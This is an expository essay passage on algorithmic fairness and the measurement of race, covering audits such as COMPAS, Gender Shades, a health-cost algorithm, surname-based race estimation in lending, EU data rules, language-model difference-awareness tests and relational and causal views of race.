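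Researchers later examined whether COMPAS was worth using. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) summarises research from 2018, in which a simple model with only two inputs was as accurate and as fair as COMPAS, and research from 2024, in which using COMPAS reduced confinement overall but widened racial disparities. Every side in these disputes, including the company, needed the sheriff's race labels to make its case.

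### Gender Shades

The sheriff's office already had labels, but Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had to make their own for *Gender Shades* (2018). The paper audited commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by sex and by skin type, using a scale dermatologists had developed, rather than by race.

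IBM's software classified gender correctly about 88% of the time, but this overall accuracy concealed that it misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and only 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's software misclassified 20.8%. The standard test sets helped conceal such differences because most of the people in them had lighter skin, about 80% and 86% in the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined.

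*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, retested the three companies from the first audit. All three had released new versions within about seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The paper also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found that their software misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. This was not a controlled experiment, and the first three companies might have improved anyway, but the contrast suggests that publishing the figures contributed to the improvement.

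A false match by a face recognition system can lead to an arrest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. Many of them falsely matched different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white, though the gap varied widely between algorithms. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a face recognition system that, by the commission's account, wrongly identified shoppers as shoplifters. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) lists the case among 15 US legal actions and complaints, and names missing information about group membership as one of five obstacles that research could help to remove. In the Rite Aid case, the commission compared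 stores by the racial make-up of their neighbourhoods.

### The health-cost algorithm

The audit with the clearest result is *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. It examined a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more of a nurse's time. The program left out race. It used past insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

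The researchers studied the records of 6,079 patients who identified themselves as Black and 43,539 who identified themselves as white at one large teaching hospital. At the score that led to automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Ranking people by cost therefore put sick Black patients behind healthier white ones. Closing the gap would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

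The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. A new version, which predicted a mixture of health and cost and still did not take race as an input, cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. The researchers needed the hospital's racial records to find the fault, but they could repair it by changing what the program predicted.

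This case also avoids the problem that has prolonged the COMPAS dispute. Arrests may themselves reflect racial bias, and the Broward data contain nothing better to check them against. The hospital had laboratory results and diagnoses as well as bills, so the researchers could measure how ill people were without relying on cost, the measure they suspected of bias. Diagnoses also depend on access to care, but that would make Black patients look healthier than they were, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

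A colour-blind institution could accept an audit like this one without changing its principles, because no patient's treatment depended on their recorded race. It would still have to let the hospital keep the data, which exposes patients to some risk of leaks and misuse.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

American lenders must avoid racial discrimination, but in most cases they don't know their applicants' race. Federal rules generally forbid them to ask about race when people apply for credit cards, car loans and other non-mortgage credit, with an exception for lenders that are testing themselves for discrimination. Mortgage lenders must ask, though applicants can decline to answer. For other credit, lenders commonly estimate race from surnames and addresses, using a formula called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. LinkedIn's audit, described earlier, combines the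 same kinds of data.

The formula starts from a Census Bureau table that gives a racial breakdown for each surname that at least 100 people share. In a hypothetical example, 70% of the people with an applicant's surname are white, 25% are Black and 5% are Hispanic. The lender then looks up the applicant's census block group, a small neighbourhood, which in this example has 500 white, 1,000 Black and 500 Hispanic residents.

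The lender calculates the fraction of each group's national population that lives in this neighbourhood. With rounded national populations of 200 million, 40 million and 50 million, that gives 2.5, 25 and 10 people per million. It then multiplies these figures by the surname shares and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Using the neighbourhood's own racial shares instead would count the national population twice, since the surname table already reflects the size of each group.

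| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Residents here per million of the group nationally | 2.5 | 25 | 10 |
| Product | 1.75 | 6.25 | 0.50 |
| Estimated probability (product ÷ 8.5) | 20.6% | 73.5% | 5.9% |

In symbols, P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race). The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, where someone lives is unrelated to their surname. The audit counts this applicant as 0.735 of a Black applicant and, if the lender approves the loan, adds 0.735 to the total of approved Black applicants.

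Some errors come from the inputs. Many Hispanic and Asian surnames are distinctive, but Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the estimate for a Black applicant depends heavily on the neighbourhood. The method will classify a Black family in a mostly white suburb as white. It also does badly with Native Americans and people of mixed race, and a woman's estimated race may change if she takes her husband's surname. In a 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane tested BISG on mortgage applicants whose race they knew. When they counted someone as Black only if the estimated probability was at least 80%, the method found fewer than a quarter of the Black applicants. The lenders who paid for the study had an interest in that result, and few researchers would defend using such a cut-off for this purpose.

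A cut-off also distorts the measured gap between Black and white applicants, as Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues explained in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019). The people whom the formula confidently labels Black live mostly in heavily Black neighbourhoods, which tend to be poorer, and lenders approve fewer loans there for everyone. An auditor who counts only those applicants as Black will often overstate the gap.

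Using the probabilities themselves, as in the example above, avoids that problem but can miss disparities among people with the same probability. Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and a neighbourhood and are each assigned a 50% probability of being Black. Fifty are Black and 50 are white. The lender approves all the white applicants (100%) and 30 of the Black ones (60%). The formula splits the 80 approvals equally, giving 40 to each group, and reports an 80% approval rate for both. So the method detects discrimination that works through names and neighbourhoods far better than it detects a loan officer who sees applicants in person and turns them down because they are Black. This matters less for an automated lender that never sees the applicant, because much of what its model could pick up about race comes through geography.

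### Fair-lending programmes in practice

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders use these estimates. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. These teams first review the variables that go into a model. Many keep coloured lists, with red for variables that modellers may not use, yellow for ones that need study and green for those with an obvious connection to credit. They judge a variable partly by how closely it tracks a protected characteristic such as race.

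The models that matter most, such as those that approve loans or set prices, then go through a test for disparate impact, or unequal effects. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. The postcode lender above would score 20/80, or 0.25. Under an old rule of thumb from employment law, anything below 0.8 is a warning sign. Chien and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers often give this rule more weight than it has in law. If the team finds a disparity, it usually looks for a less discriminatory model that predicts about as well. Most interviewees said they do this by removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

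Disparate treatment, which means deciding by race, is illegal, and many lenders take this to mean that they must not use racial data to build a model, even to make it fairer. Many therefore keep the data from their modellers. One lender's engineer said that a modeller whose work failed the bias test could not see the analysis and "wouldn't know how to change it". Another lender lets its modellers run an automatic bias check but limits the number of runs, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the racial data from the results.

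The interviews also show that lenders have little obligation to act on a disparity they detect. Executives decide whether to adopt a fairer model, and some firms reject any loss of accuracy, although they tolerate larger losses when a model goes out of date. One lender compares each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and regards the model as low-risk if it doesn't widen the gap between groups. That approach takes the historical gap as given, much as equality of opportunity does. Another lender often skips fairness testing for ordinary credit models. Because regulators accept estimates of race, lenders have little reason to ask people for it, even where the law would let them.

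Interviewees said they tested for discrimination mainly because regulators might examine them, which regulators can do without waiting for a complaint. That prospect has since weakened. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 21 July, in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau states that the main federal law on credit discrimination does not cover disparate impact. The Bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact in examinations. The law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed. Courts have consistently read the law as covering disparate impact, and the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages. But if interviewees were right about their own motives, many lenders will now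 test less.

Racial data can also lead to a bad correction. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six published ways of adjusting the output of a system that flags students at risk of dropping out of a college in Ontario, Canada, using 168,550 student records with demographic labels. Two of the adjustments favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. Some brought the fairness scores closer together while errors for particular groups stayed the same or got worse. The study covered only one college, and the researchers could not alter the model itself, a limit shared by many institutions that buy their software.

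### What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 added an exception that let providers, the companies that develop AI systems, use such data to detect and correct bias in "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring.

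The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems. According to the law's preamble, this is because a scoring tool for public permits can shut a group out of public services even if the Act doesn't count it as high-risk. Before the change, the EU's data protection authorities had asked that the use of such data remain "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps those words.

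It also keeps six conditions. An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must also limit reuse of the data and protect people's identities, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once the bias is gone or the storage period ends, and record why it needed the data.

Two of these conditions make audits like those described above harder. Outside researchers found the fault in the health-cost algorithm, and, read literally, the ban on access by other parties would make it hard for a European hospital to give such researchers the data. Deleting the data after a correction also makes it harder to check later whether the correction lasted, as Raji and Buolamwini did with the face software. But the conditions reduce the chance that a list of people by ethnicity will reach someone who would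 misuse it, which is a serious concern in countries whose population registers the German occupiers used.

Article 4a doesn't require most organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must do so, but the European Union has postponed that duty to December 2027 for areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The exception also doesn't help where data was never collected, and French employers, for example, have little data on race.

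### Language models that treat every group the same

A language model has no column for race in its data that developers could delete, but they must still decide whether to train it to answer as though groups never differed. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models encourage this by rewarding a model for treating groups alike. The tests typically swap one group's name for another's and check that the answer stays the same.

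One test of AI systems has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four sets concern facts, including US law. One question describes a clothing shop with a no-headwear rule and asks which the shop might forbid a job interviewee to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the baseball cap, because the law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice. The other four sets concern values, such as whether a stereotype does more harm when people apply it to one group than to another.

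Each model received two scores. "Difference awareness" is the share of questions in the first half for which the model picks the right group. "Contextual awareness" divides the number of those correct picks by the same number plus the number of times the model picks a group in the second half, where it shouldn't. If a model picks the right group for 700 of 1,000 questions in the first half and picks a group 500 times in the second, its difference awareness is 70% and its contextual awareness is 700/(700 + 500), or about 58%.

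The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored nearly perfectly on the usual fairness tests but rarely above 75% on the new ones. More capable models were better at contextual awareness but no better at difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

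Newer models have the same habit, but changing the prompt can partly overcome it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four question sets about values. The researchers first asked each model whether the situation justified treating the groups differently, then asked for its answer. This method produced the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. The researchers conclude that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule.

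However, the prompt seems to have replaced a blanket rule of equal treatment with its opposite, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Half the questions in each set call for equal treatment, but on questions about who needs more representation in an occupation, eight of the ten models classified at least 96% of situations as justifying a difference. In two of the four sets, giving the model the correct verdict for the first step barely changed its final answers.

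The questions about values also have disputed answers. One is whether there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans, white Americans or neither as management analysts, and the answer scored as correct is "Black Americans" because they are underrepresented in that job. Coleman Hughes would presumably answer "neither" on principle, even given the same statistics, and be marked wrong. The questions about facts don't have this weakness. For example, the claim that the US draft has applied equally to men and women is false on any view of fairness.

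## The case for measuring race as a social relation

The audits described so far give each person one racial label, or one set of probabilities, and compare outcomes between labels. In a 2020 paper written at Google, Hanna and colleagues support such comparisons but argue that researchers misunderstand what the labels record. Most fairness research treats race as an attribute of each person, while Hanna and colleagues describe it as a relation that institutions produce by sorting people into groups and ranking the groups.

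On the relational view, race resembles tenancy more than height. A person alone on an island would have the same height but could not be a tenant, because tenancy requires a landlord, a lease and a court to enforce it. Race, on this view, similarly depends on institutions such as census offices, police forces, lenders and schools. Datasets nevertheless store race the way they store height, as a value in a column.

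The variables a dataset records affect which explanations an analyst can find. In the health-cost study, part of the gap in spending came from Black patients' poorer access to care. If a dataset records race but not access to care, the analyst can link the gap only to race.

Hanna and colleagues also object to the symmetry of the fairness formulas. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity stay the same if an auditor swaps the two groups' labels, so a shortfall in loans to white applicants counts as much as the same shortfall in loans to Black applicants. Drawing on critical race theory and Black feminist scholarship, they argue that this treats groups with very different histories as interchangeable. A defender of colour-blindness would call the symmetry a merit. Better measurement won't settle this disagreement because it is a moral one.

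### One man, six answers

If race is a relation, different people can see the same person as belonging to different races. Hanna and colleagues adapt a list of dimensions of race from the sociologist Wendy Roth. The table applies the list to Rafael, an invented New Yorker whose parents came from the Dominican Republic.

| Dimension | How researchers record it | Rafael |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how he identifies | Dominican |
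| Self-classified race | The box he ticks on a form | Hispanic or Latino |
| Observed race, from appearance | An interviewer's first impression | Black |
| Observed race, after interaction | An interviewer's judgement after hearing his accent and surname | Hispanic |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Hispanic |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture and similar features | Dark brown skin, tightly curled hair |

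For a researcher studying whether police stop drivers because of their race, the relevant dimension is observed race from appearance, because an officer who watches Rafael drive past knows only what he looks like. Suppose a town has 900 drivers. Officers see 300 of them as Black and stop 30% of those, compared with 10% of the other 600. On forms, 200 of those 300 drivers tick "Black" and 100, like Rafael, tick "Hispanic". Among the other 600 drivers, 500 tick "White" and 100 tick "Hispanic".

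Suppose police in a town stop 30% of the drivers they take for Black and 10% of all others. They take every Black driver, half of Hispanic drivers and no white drivers for Black. A researcher who sorts drivers by the race they report on a form will find stop rates of 30% for Black drivers, 10% for white drivers and 20% for Hispanic drivers. The 20% rate is an average of Hispanic drivers who face a 30% chance of a stop and those who face a 10% chance. The researcher could misread it as evidence that officers profile Hispanic people as a group, but less severely than Black people.

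A study of voting needs another measure. Whether Rafael joins a registration drive run by a Dominican association depends on how he sees himself, which an officer cannot tell by looking at him. The ticked box is a poor substitute, because it groups him with Cuban and Mexican Americans whose politics may differ from his. Hanna and colleagues therefore pair voting with racial identity, and pair vital statistics, such as death rates, with the ticked box.

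This view also clarifies some of the audits already described. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type because a camera responds to skin, regardless of the race a person reports. The French Defender of Rights asked men how others saw them, which measures reflected race. That is a sensible substitute when nobody has recorded the officer's impression, but it would misclassify Rafael, who assumes that strangers take him for Hispanic. Lenders' estimates from census tables approximate self-reported race, while a loan officer reacts to the applicant's appearance and voice.

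### Comparing ways of recording race

In *So What "Should" We Use?* (2017), Howell and Emerson compared five ways of recording race, using a national survey from 2006, the Portraits of American Life Study. They tested how well each predicted household income, education and people's ratings of their own health. The sociology magazine Contexts, in *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality*, describes the five:

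- the census scheme, with seven categories, none of them Hispanic
- a combined scheme that adds Hispanic to the census categories
- a "pentagon" of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American
- a three-way scheme of Whites, "Honorary Whites" and "Collective Black"
- a rating of skin colour that disregards ancestry

The pentagon did best overall and skin colour did worst. Contexts concludes that inequality follows racial group membership, not appearance. That goes too far, because the comparison covered only three outcomes, and appearance may matter much more for a police stop. Income and education also pass down through families. A light-skinned Black American and a white American may score the same on a colour scale even though banks gave their grandparents very different chances of buying a house.

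Hanna and colleagues cite the comparison to show that the choice of measure matters. But it also weakens their case a little, because a simple scheme that closely resembles the five federal categories of 1977 did best overall. An engineer could take that as a reason to keep using the usual race column.

A larger test was less encouraging. Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026), in *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979 and has four measures of race. They coded these measures in 29 ways and tested how well each version accounted for wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline, separately for women and men. The best version depended on the outcome, the respondents' sex and the statistical criterion.

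The survey's default race variable never ranked first, although researchers use it widely. In 1978, staff sorted people into three categories, Black, Hispanic, and everyone else, using a mix of appearance, the father's race, the language spoken at home and a list of Spanish surnames. Interviewers were told to count Filipinos as Hispanic. Researchers often relabel "everyone else" as "White".

When Williams-Baron and Saperstein used two measures of race together, their results suggested that it is important to include the race interviewers observed. The relational view predicts this, since how others treat a person should matter as well as the person's own answer. However, they judged measures by how well they predicted outcomes, and they warn against choosing on that basis alone. For example, a label can predict wages well without capturing what employers respond to.

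### Counterfactual fairness

Many fairness researchers have moved from comparing groups to asking what race causes. The best-known definition of this sort comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for every outcome y and every other group a′:

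P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

X, A and Ŷ are the recorded facts, the protected attribute and the prediction, as before. U stands for unrecorded background facts about the person that no recorded fact causes. "A←a′" means that the modeller sets the person's group to a′ and recalculates everything that group membership influences. Both sides refer to the same person, whose actual group is a.

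Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simplified version with numbers, U is a driver's aggression, A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and X = U + A is the driver's taste for red. The insurer sees a driver with A = 1 and X = 3, and works through three steps:

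1. Infer the background fact: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Change the group: set A to 0.
3. Recalculate: X = 2 + 0 = 2.

If the insurer charges $100 for each point of X, this driver pays $300 but would have paid $200 as a member of the other group, so the price is unfair. If it charges $100 for each point of U instead, the driver pays $200 in either group. An insurer that refuses to look at A cannot work out U, so it keeps overcharging.

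A test on real data used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools to predict first-year grades. One method estimated the part of each student's entrance-test score and earlier grades that race and sex did not account for, and used only that part. Its typical error was 0.918, less than 3% higher than the 0.894 of a model that simply left out race and sex.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness adds little to the older definition, demographic parity. The two coincide in the insurance example because aggression is equally common in both groups, so both pay the same average price. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that they are equivalent in general. Counterfactual fairness also depends on racial records, and the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*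 (2025) notes that auditors cannot apply measures of this type directly when demographic information is incomplete.

### Can anyone be identical except for race?

The insurer's calculation assumes that the modeller can change A in the equation X = U + A and leave the rest of the equation alone. This assumption is called modularity. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it does not hold for sex or race.

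Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. A causal analyst would treat sex as a cause of both the choice of department and the admission decision, and then separate its direct effect on admission from its effect through the choice of department. This means asking how women would have fared if as many women as men had applied to study mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that men's and women's different paths into mathematics are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. Sex would mean something else in a world without that pattern, so we learn little from the answer about whether Berkeley actually discriminated.

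They compare this with religion. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the rock and the window exist independently. Being Catholic does not cause belief in the pope's authority in that way, because the belief is part of what makes the religion Catholicism. A modular model would let the analyst move every Catholic from Sunday Mass to Saturday synagogue services while everything else about Catholicism stayed the same.

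Hanna and colleagues report similar objections that race shapes so much of a person's life that it makes no sense to describe two people as identical except for race. A modeller who imagines one of the law students as a different race has to decide whether to change the student's neighbourhood, school and family wealth too. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that the definition gives no result until someone has chosen which imaginary worlds to compare. The diagrams also tend to put race at the start, with arrows leading only outwards. But Hanna and colleagues cite research by the sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner suggesting that people who gain income may "lighten" the race they report on surveys, and that people who lose a job or go to prison may "darken" it. If so, an arrest can affect the label that an auditor later uses to judge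 whether the arrest was biased.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't offer a rule for distinguishing the features that make up a category from the effects of belonging to it. The distinction matters because, if low home ownership is part of what being Black means in the United States, race cannot have caused it. But a bank's refusal to lend in Black neighbourhoods can have caused it, and the bank could have acted otherwise. If their objection succeeds, researchers can't ask about the effect of race, but they can still ask about the effects of racism.

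Some technical work tries to keep counterfactuals without assuming modularity. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals. The modeller asks what earlier circumstances would have had to differ for a person's race to be different, and follows the consequences, rather than changing race directly. This avoids the assumption, but someone still has to decide which earlier circumstances could plausibly have differed.

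### The bundle of sticks

Statisticians had long debated the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which Paul Holland published in 1986. It seemed to exclude race from causal research, because experimenters cannot assign race. In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) replied that race is a composite and researchers can vary some of its parts. In a 2015 post, *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, Wasow quotes a list of such parts that includes skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status.

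The standard example is a 2004 experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Some CVs had a typically white name, such as Emily, and others a typically Black name, such as Lakisha. Those with white names received about 50% more calls. Kusner and colleagues defend their diagrams in a similar way, saying that "race" in them is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make all of them at once.

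Critics disagree about what such an experiment varies. The political scientist Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorsed the bundle approach but suspected that researchers were changing the conditions in which people perceive race rather than race itself. Kohler-Hausmann has argued that name experiments cannot isolate the effect of race, though she accepts that they can sometimes support a judgement that employers discriminated. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* contends that neither side explains how researchers actually test for discrimination, even in an experiment as simple as this one. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because researchers often cannot meet the conditions for inferring that it is.

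The dispute matters less to a regulator than it seems to, since on either account employers responded worse to the same CV when it carried a Black name. It matters more to someone who wants to divide a racial gap into shares, such as 40% for neighbourhood and 20% for language. Researchers could test whether such a division is legitimate by varying two parts of the bundle at once, such as name and address. Suppose an address in a poor area lowers the response rate by two percentage points with a white name and by six with a Black name. The address would then have no single effect, because its effect would depend on the rest of the bundle. That would support Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, while equal effects would support treating the parts separately.

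### Race as a position

Hanna and colleagues set out to "denaturalize without dematerializing" race, a phrase they take from the anthropologist Amade M'charek. They want researchers to stop treating race as a fact of biology without concluding that it is unreal, and to keep tracking its physical consequences. A health researcher following this advice would reject the idea that Black Americans are naturally prone to heart disease, but would still count how many of them die of it.

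The philosopher Sally Haslanger defines race as a social relation in papers collected in *Resisting Reality* (2012). She counts a group as a race in a particular society if that society subordinates or privileges its members economically, politically, legally or socially, and singles them out for this treatment by bodily features, real or imagined, that people take as evidence of ancestry in a certain part of the world.

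On this definition, white people are a race for the same sort of reason that Black people are. A person can also change race by moving to a country where people interpret the same features differently, and races would disappear if the hierarchy did. Haslanger and Appiah both deny that races are biological, but Appiah concludes that there are no races, while Haslanger concludes that races exist as social positions. She chose her definition partly because she thought it would help people identify and fight injustice, and she does not claim that it matches what most people mean by "race".

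That choice has drawbacks. The philosopher Chike Jeffers has argued that races are also cultures, which their members may value and want to keep after racism ends. Haslanger's definition also gives little weight to how people see themselves. Rafael may call himself Dominican, but under this definition he is Black wherever society ranks him as Black because of his looks. The definition suits a study of police stops, but using it on a census form would be high-handed.

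### What an engineer could do on Monday

Advice to treat race as "relational" is hard to put into code. Hanna and colleagues first tell researchers to ask whether they need racial labels at all. They cite work by Rashida Richardson and colleagues on 13 US jurisdictions that used software to predict crime. In nine, the software used police data produced while the jurisdiction was under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. An engineer who learned this would have grounds to reject the data without calculating any error rates by race. Public health researchers have similarly moved from asking how race affects health to asking how racism does.

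Where labels are necessary, Hanna and colleagues advise engineers to choose a dimension of race that suits the kind of inequality they are looking for, collect more than one if possible, and publish their reasons. Williams-Baron and Saperstein turn this into a list of choices, such as whether Hispanic is a race or a separate answer, how to classify people who tick several boxes, and when to merge small groups.

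Recent work also suggests adding data about institutions and places. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025) defines a social determinant as a condition that people share because of where they are, that social forces shape, and whose boundaries are drawn without regard to the characteristics of the people inside them. School funding per pupil in a postcode qualifies, but the postcode itself does not because it is only a label and, as Tang and colleagues write, "one cannot improve a zip code".

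Tang and colleagues present evidence that circumstances can vary widely within one racial group. Among African American women in California, median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. In a healthcare system with one screening guideline, white women in poor areas had their first breast-cancer screening on average more than three years later than white women in rich areas. They therefore propose Social Determinant Parity, a version of demographic parity that compares outcomes across levels of area deprivation. A lender could try it by matching its applicants' addresses to a published deprivation index.

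Comparing areas would be a useful addition to a racial audit but a poor substitute for one, because a branch could pass the comparison while turning down Black applicants and approving their white neighbours. Tang and colleagues also use a model of college admissions to argue that racial quotas can disadvantage poor applicants outside the minority group, but the model assumes that race makes no difference to academic preparation within a region, which leaves out discrimination inside schools. They also define race as an "intrinsic attribute of the individual", which Hanna and colleagues reject. Mhasawade and Chunara (2020), in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, had already criticised fairness research for considering sensitive attributes only at the level of the individual.

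Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose a test that doesn't require imagining an individual as a different race. For each piece of evidence, the engineer asks whether it would still be informative in a similar society without the relevant injustice. They compare software that sends police where past crime data predict crime with software that sends police after evenly spaced cameras have recorded a crime. They argue that in a city without a history of segregation and disinvestment, past crime would mostly be a poor guide to future crime, while a recording would still show who did what. Evidence that fails the test calls for more caution when police or courts use it to punish.

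An engineer could ask this question of each of a model's inputs in an afternoon, though the answers would often be guesses. Nobody knows, for instance, how well the COMPAS question about jailed parents would predict reoffending in a fairer country. A system that passes the test can still do harm. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that the cameras would also send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where mistakes would harm innocent residents.

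Finer measures of race also create a statistical problem, because each group shrinks as the number of categories grows. If a lender approves 30 of 50 applicants like Rafael and 70% of everyone else, the 60% rate looks worrying, but with only 50 people the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) provides tests that adjust to group size and identify when a group is too small for a given gap to be detected. The "structural" in the title refers to networks and rankings, not to racism, so the auditor still has to choose which racial label to use.

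Using several measures of race also means collecting more sensitive data about each person, which will be hard to justify under the European Union's rule that such processing must be strictly necessary. Recording observed race would bring back the practice of classifying people by their appearance. Most engineers receive data with a single race column and have no way to add another, but they can still find out who filled it in and what information they used.

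## The case for replacing racial categories with other measures

Engineers who learn how a dataset's race labels were assigned may decide that the labels are not worth keeping. Benthall and Haynes suggest a way to drop them without making the system colour-blind. Their method takes data on appearance, class and ancestry and uses unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, to look for groups that live apart from one another. It then applies the usual fairness corrections to those groups.

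The proposal follows from its proponents' view that segregation sustains racial categories. If it does, a system that treats segregated groups alike should weaken those categories. And if people assign race by appearance, class and ancestry, data on those traits should be enough to identify these groups.

### Segregation in two districts

Sociologists often measure residential segregation with the dissimilarity index:

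D = ½ Σᵢ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in district i, and W and B are the town's totals. Suppose the North district houses 80% of the town's white residents and 20% of its Black residents, and the South district houses the rest. The two shares differ by 0.6 in each district, so D = ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6.

An index of 0 means that every district has the same racial mix, and 1 means that no district contains both groups. At 0.6, 60% of one group would have to move to give every district the same mix. If 600 white residents moved from North to South, North would have 200 residents of each race and South would have 800 of each.

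Critics mostly object that the index ignores geography, since its value is the same whether the districts are adjacent or 20 miles apart. Benthall and Haynes add that calculating it requires first assigning every resident to a race.

### The same town without racial labels

Their version starts from a list of yes-or-no facts about each resident. Suppose that in this town all the Black residents and none of the white residents have African ancestry. Among Black residents, 90% have darker skin and 60% have low incomes, compared with 10% and 30% of white residents. In both groups, 10% are left-handed. The algorithm has no access to these racial breakdowns. It adds up the facts for each district and compares the results.

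| Fact | Share of North | Share of South | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African ancestry | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 0.76 |
| Darker skin | 26% | 74% | 48 points | 0.61 |
| Low income | 36% | 54% | 18 points | 0.23 |
| Left-handed | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 0 |

The weights come from principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the combination of facts on which the districts differ most. With only two districts, the weights are the gaps, rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. Each resident's score is the sum of the weights for the facts that are true of them. The designer then picks a threshold. At 0.8, the inferred group consists of everyone with at least two of the first three facts.

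If, among people of the same race, the facts are unrelated to one another and to the district, the inferred group contains 960 of the Black residents and 30 of the white ones. Its dissimilarity index is 0.56, slightly below the 0.60 for race. A lender could use the inferred group as A and, for instance, equalise approval rates among applicants who would repay.

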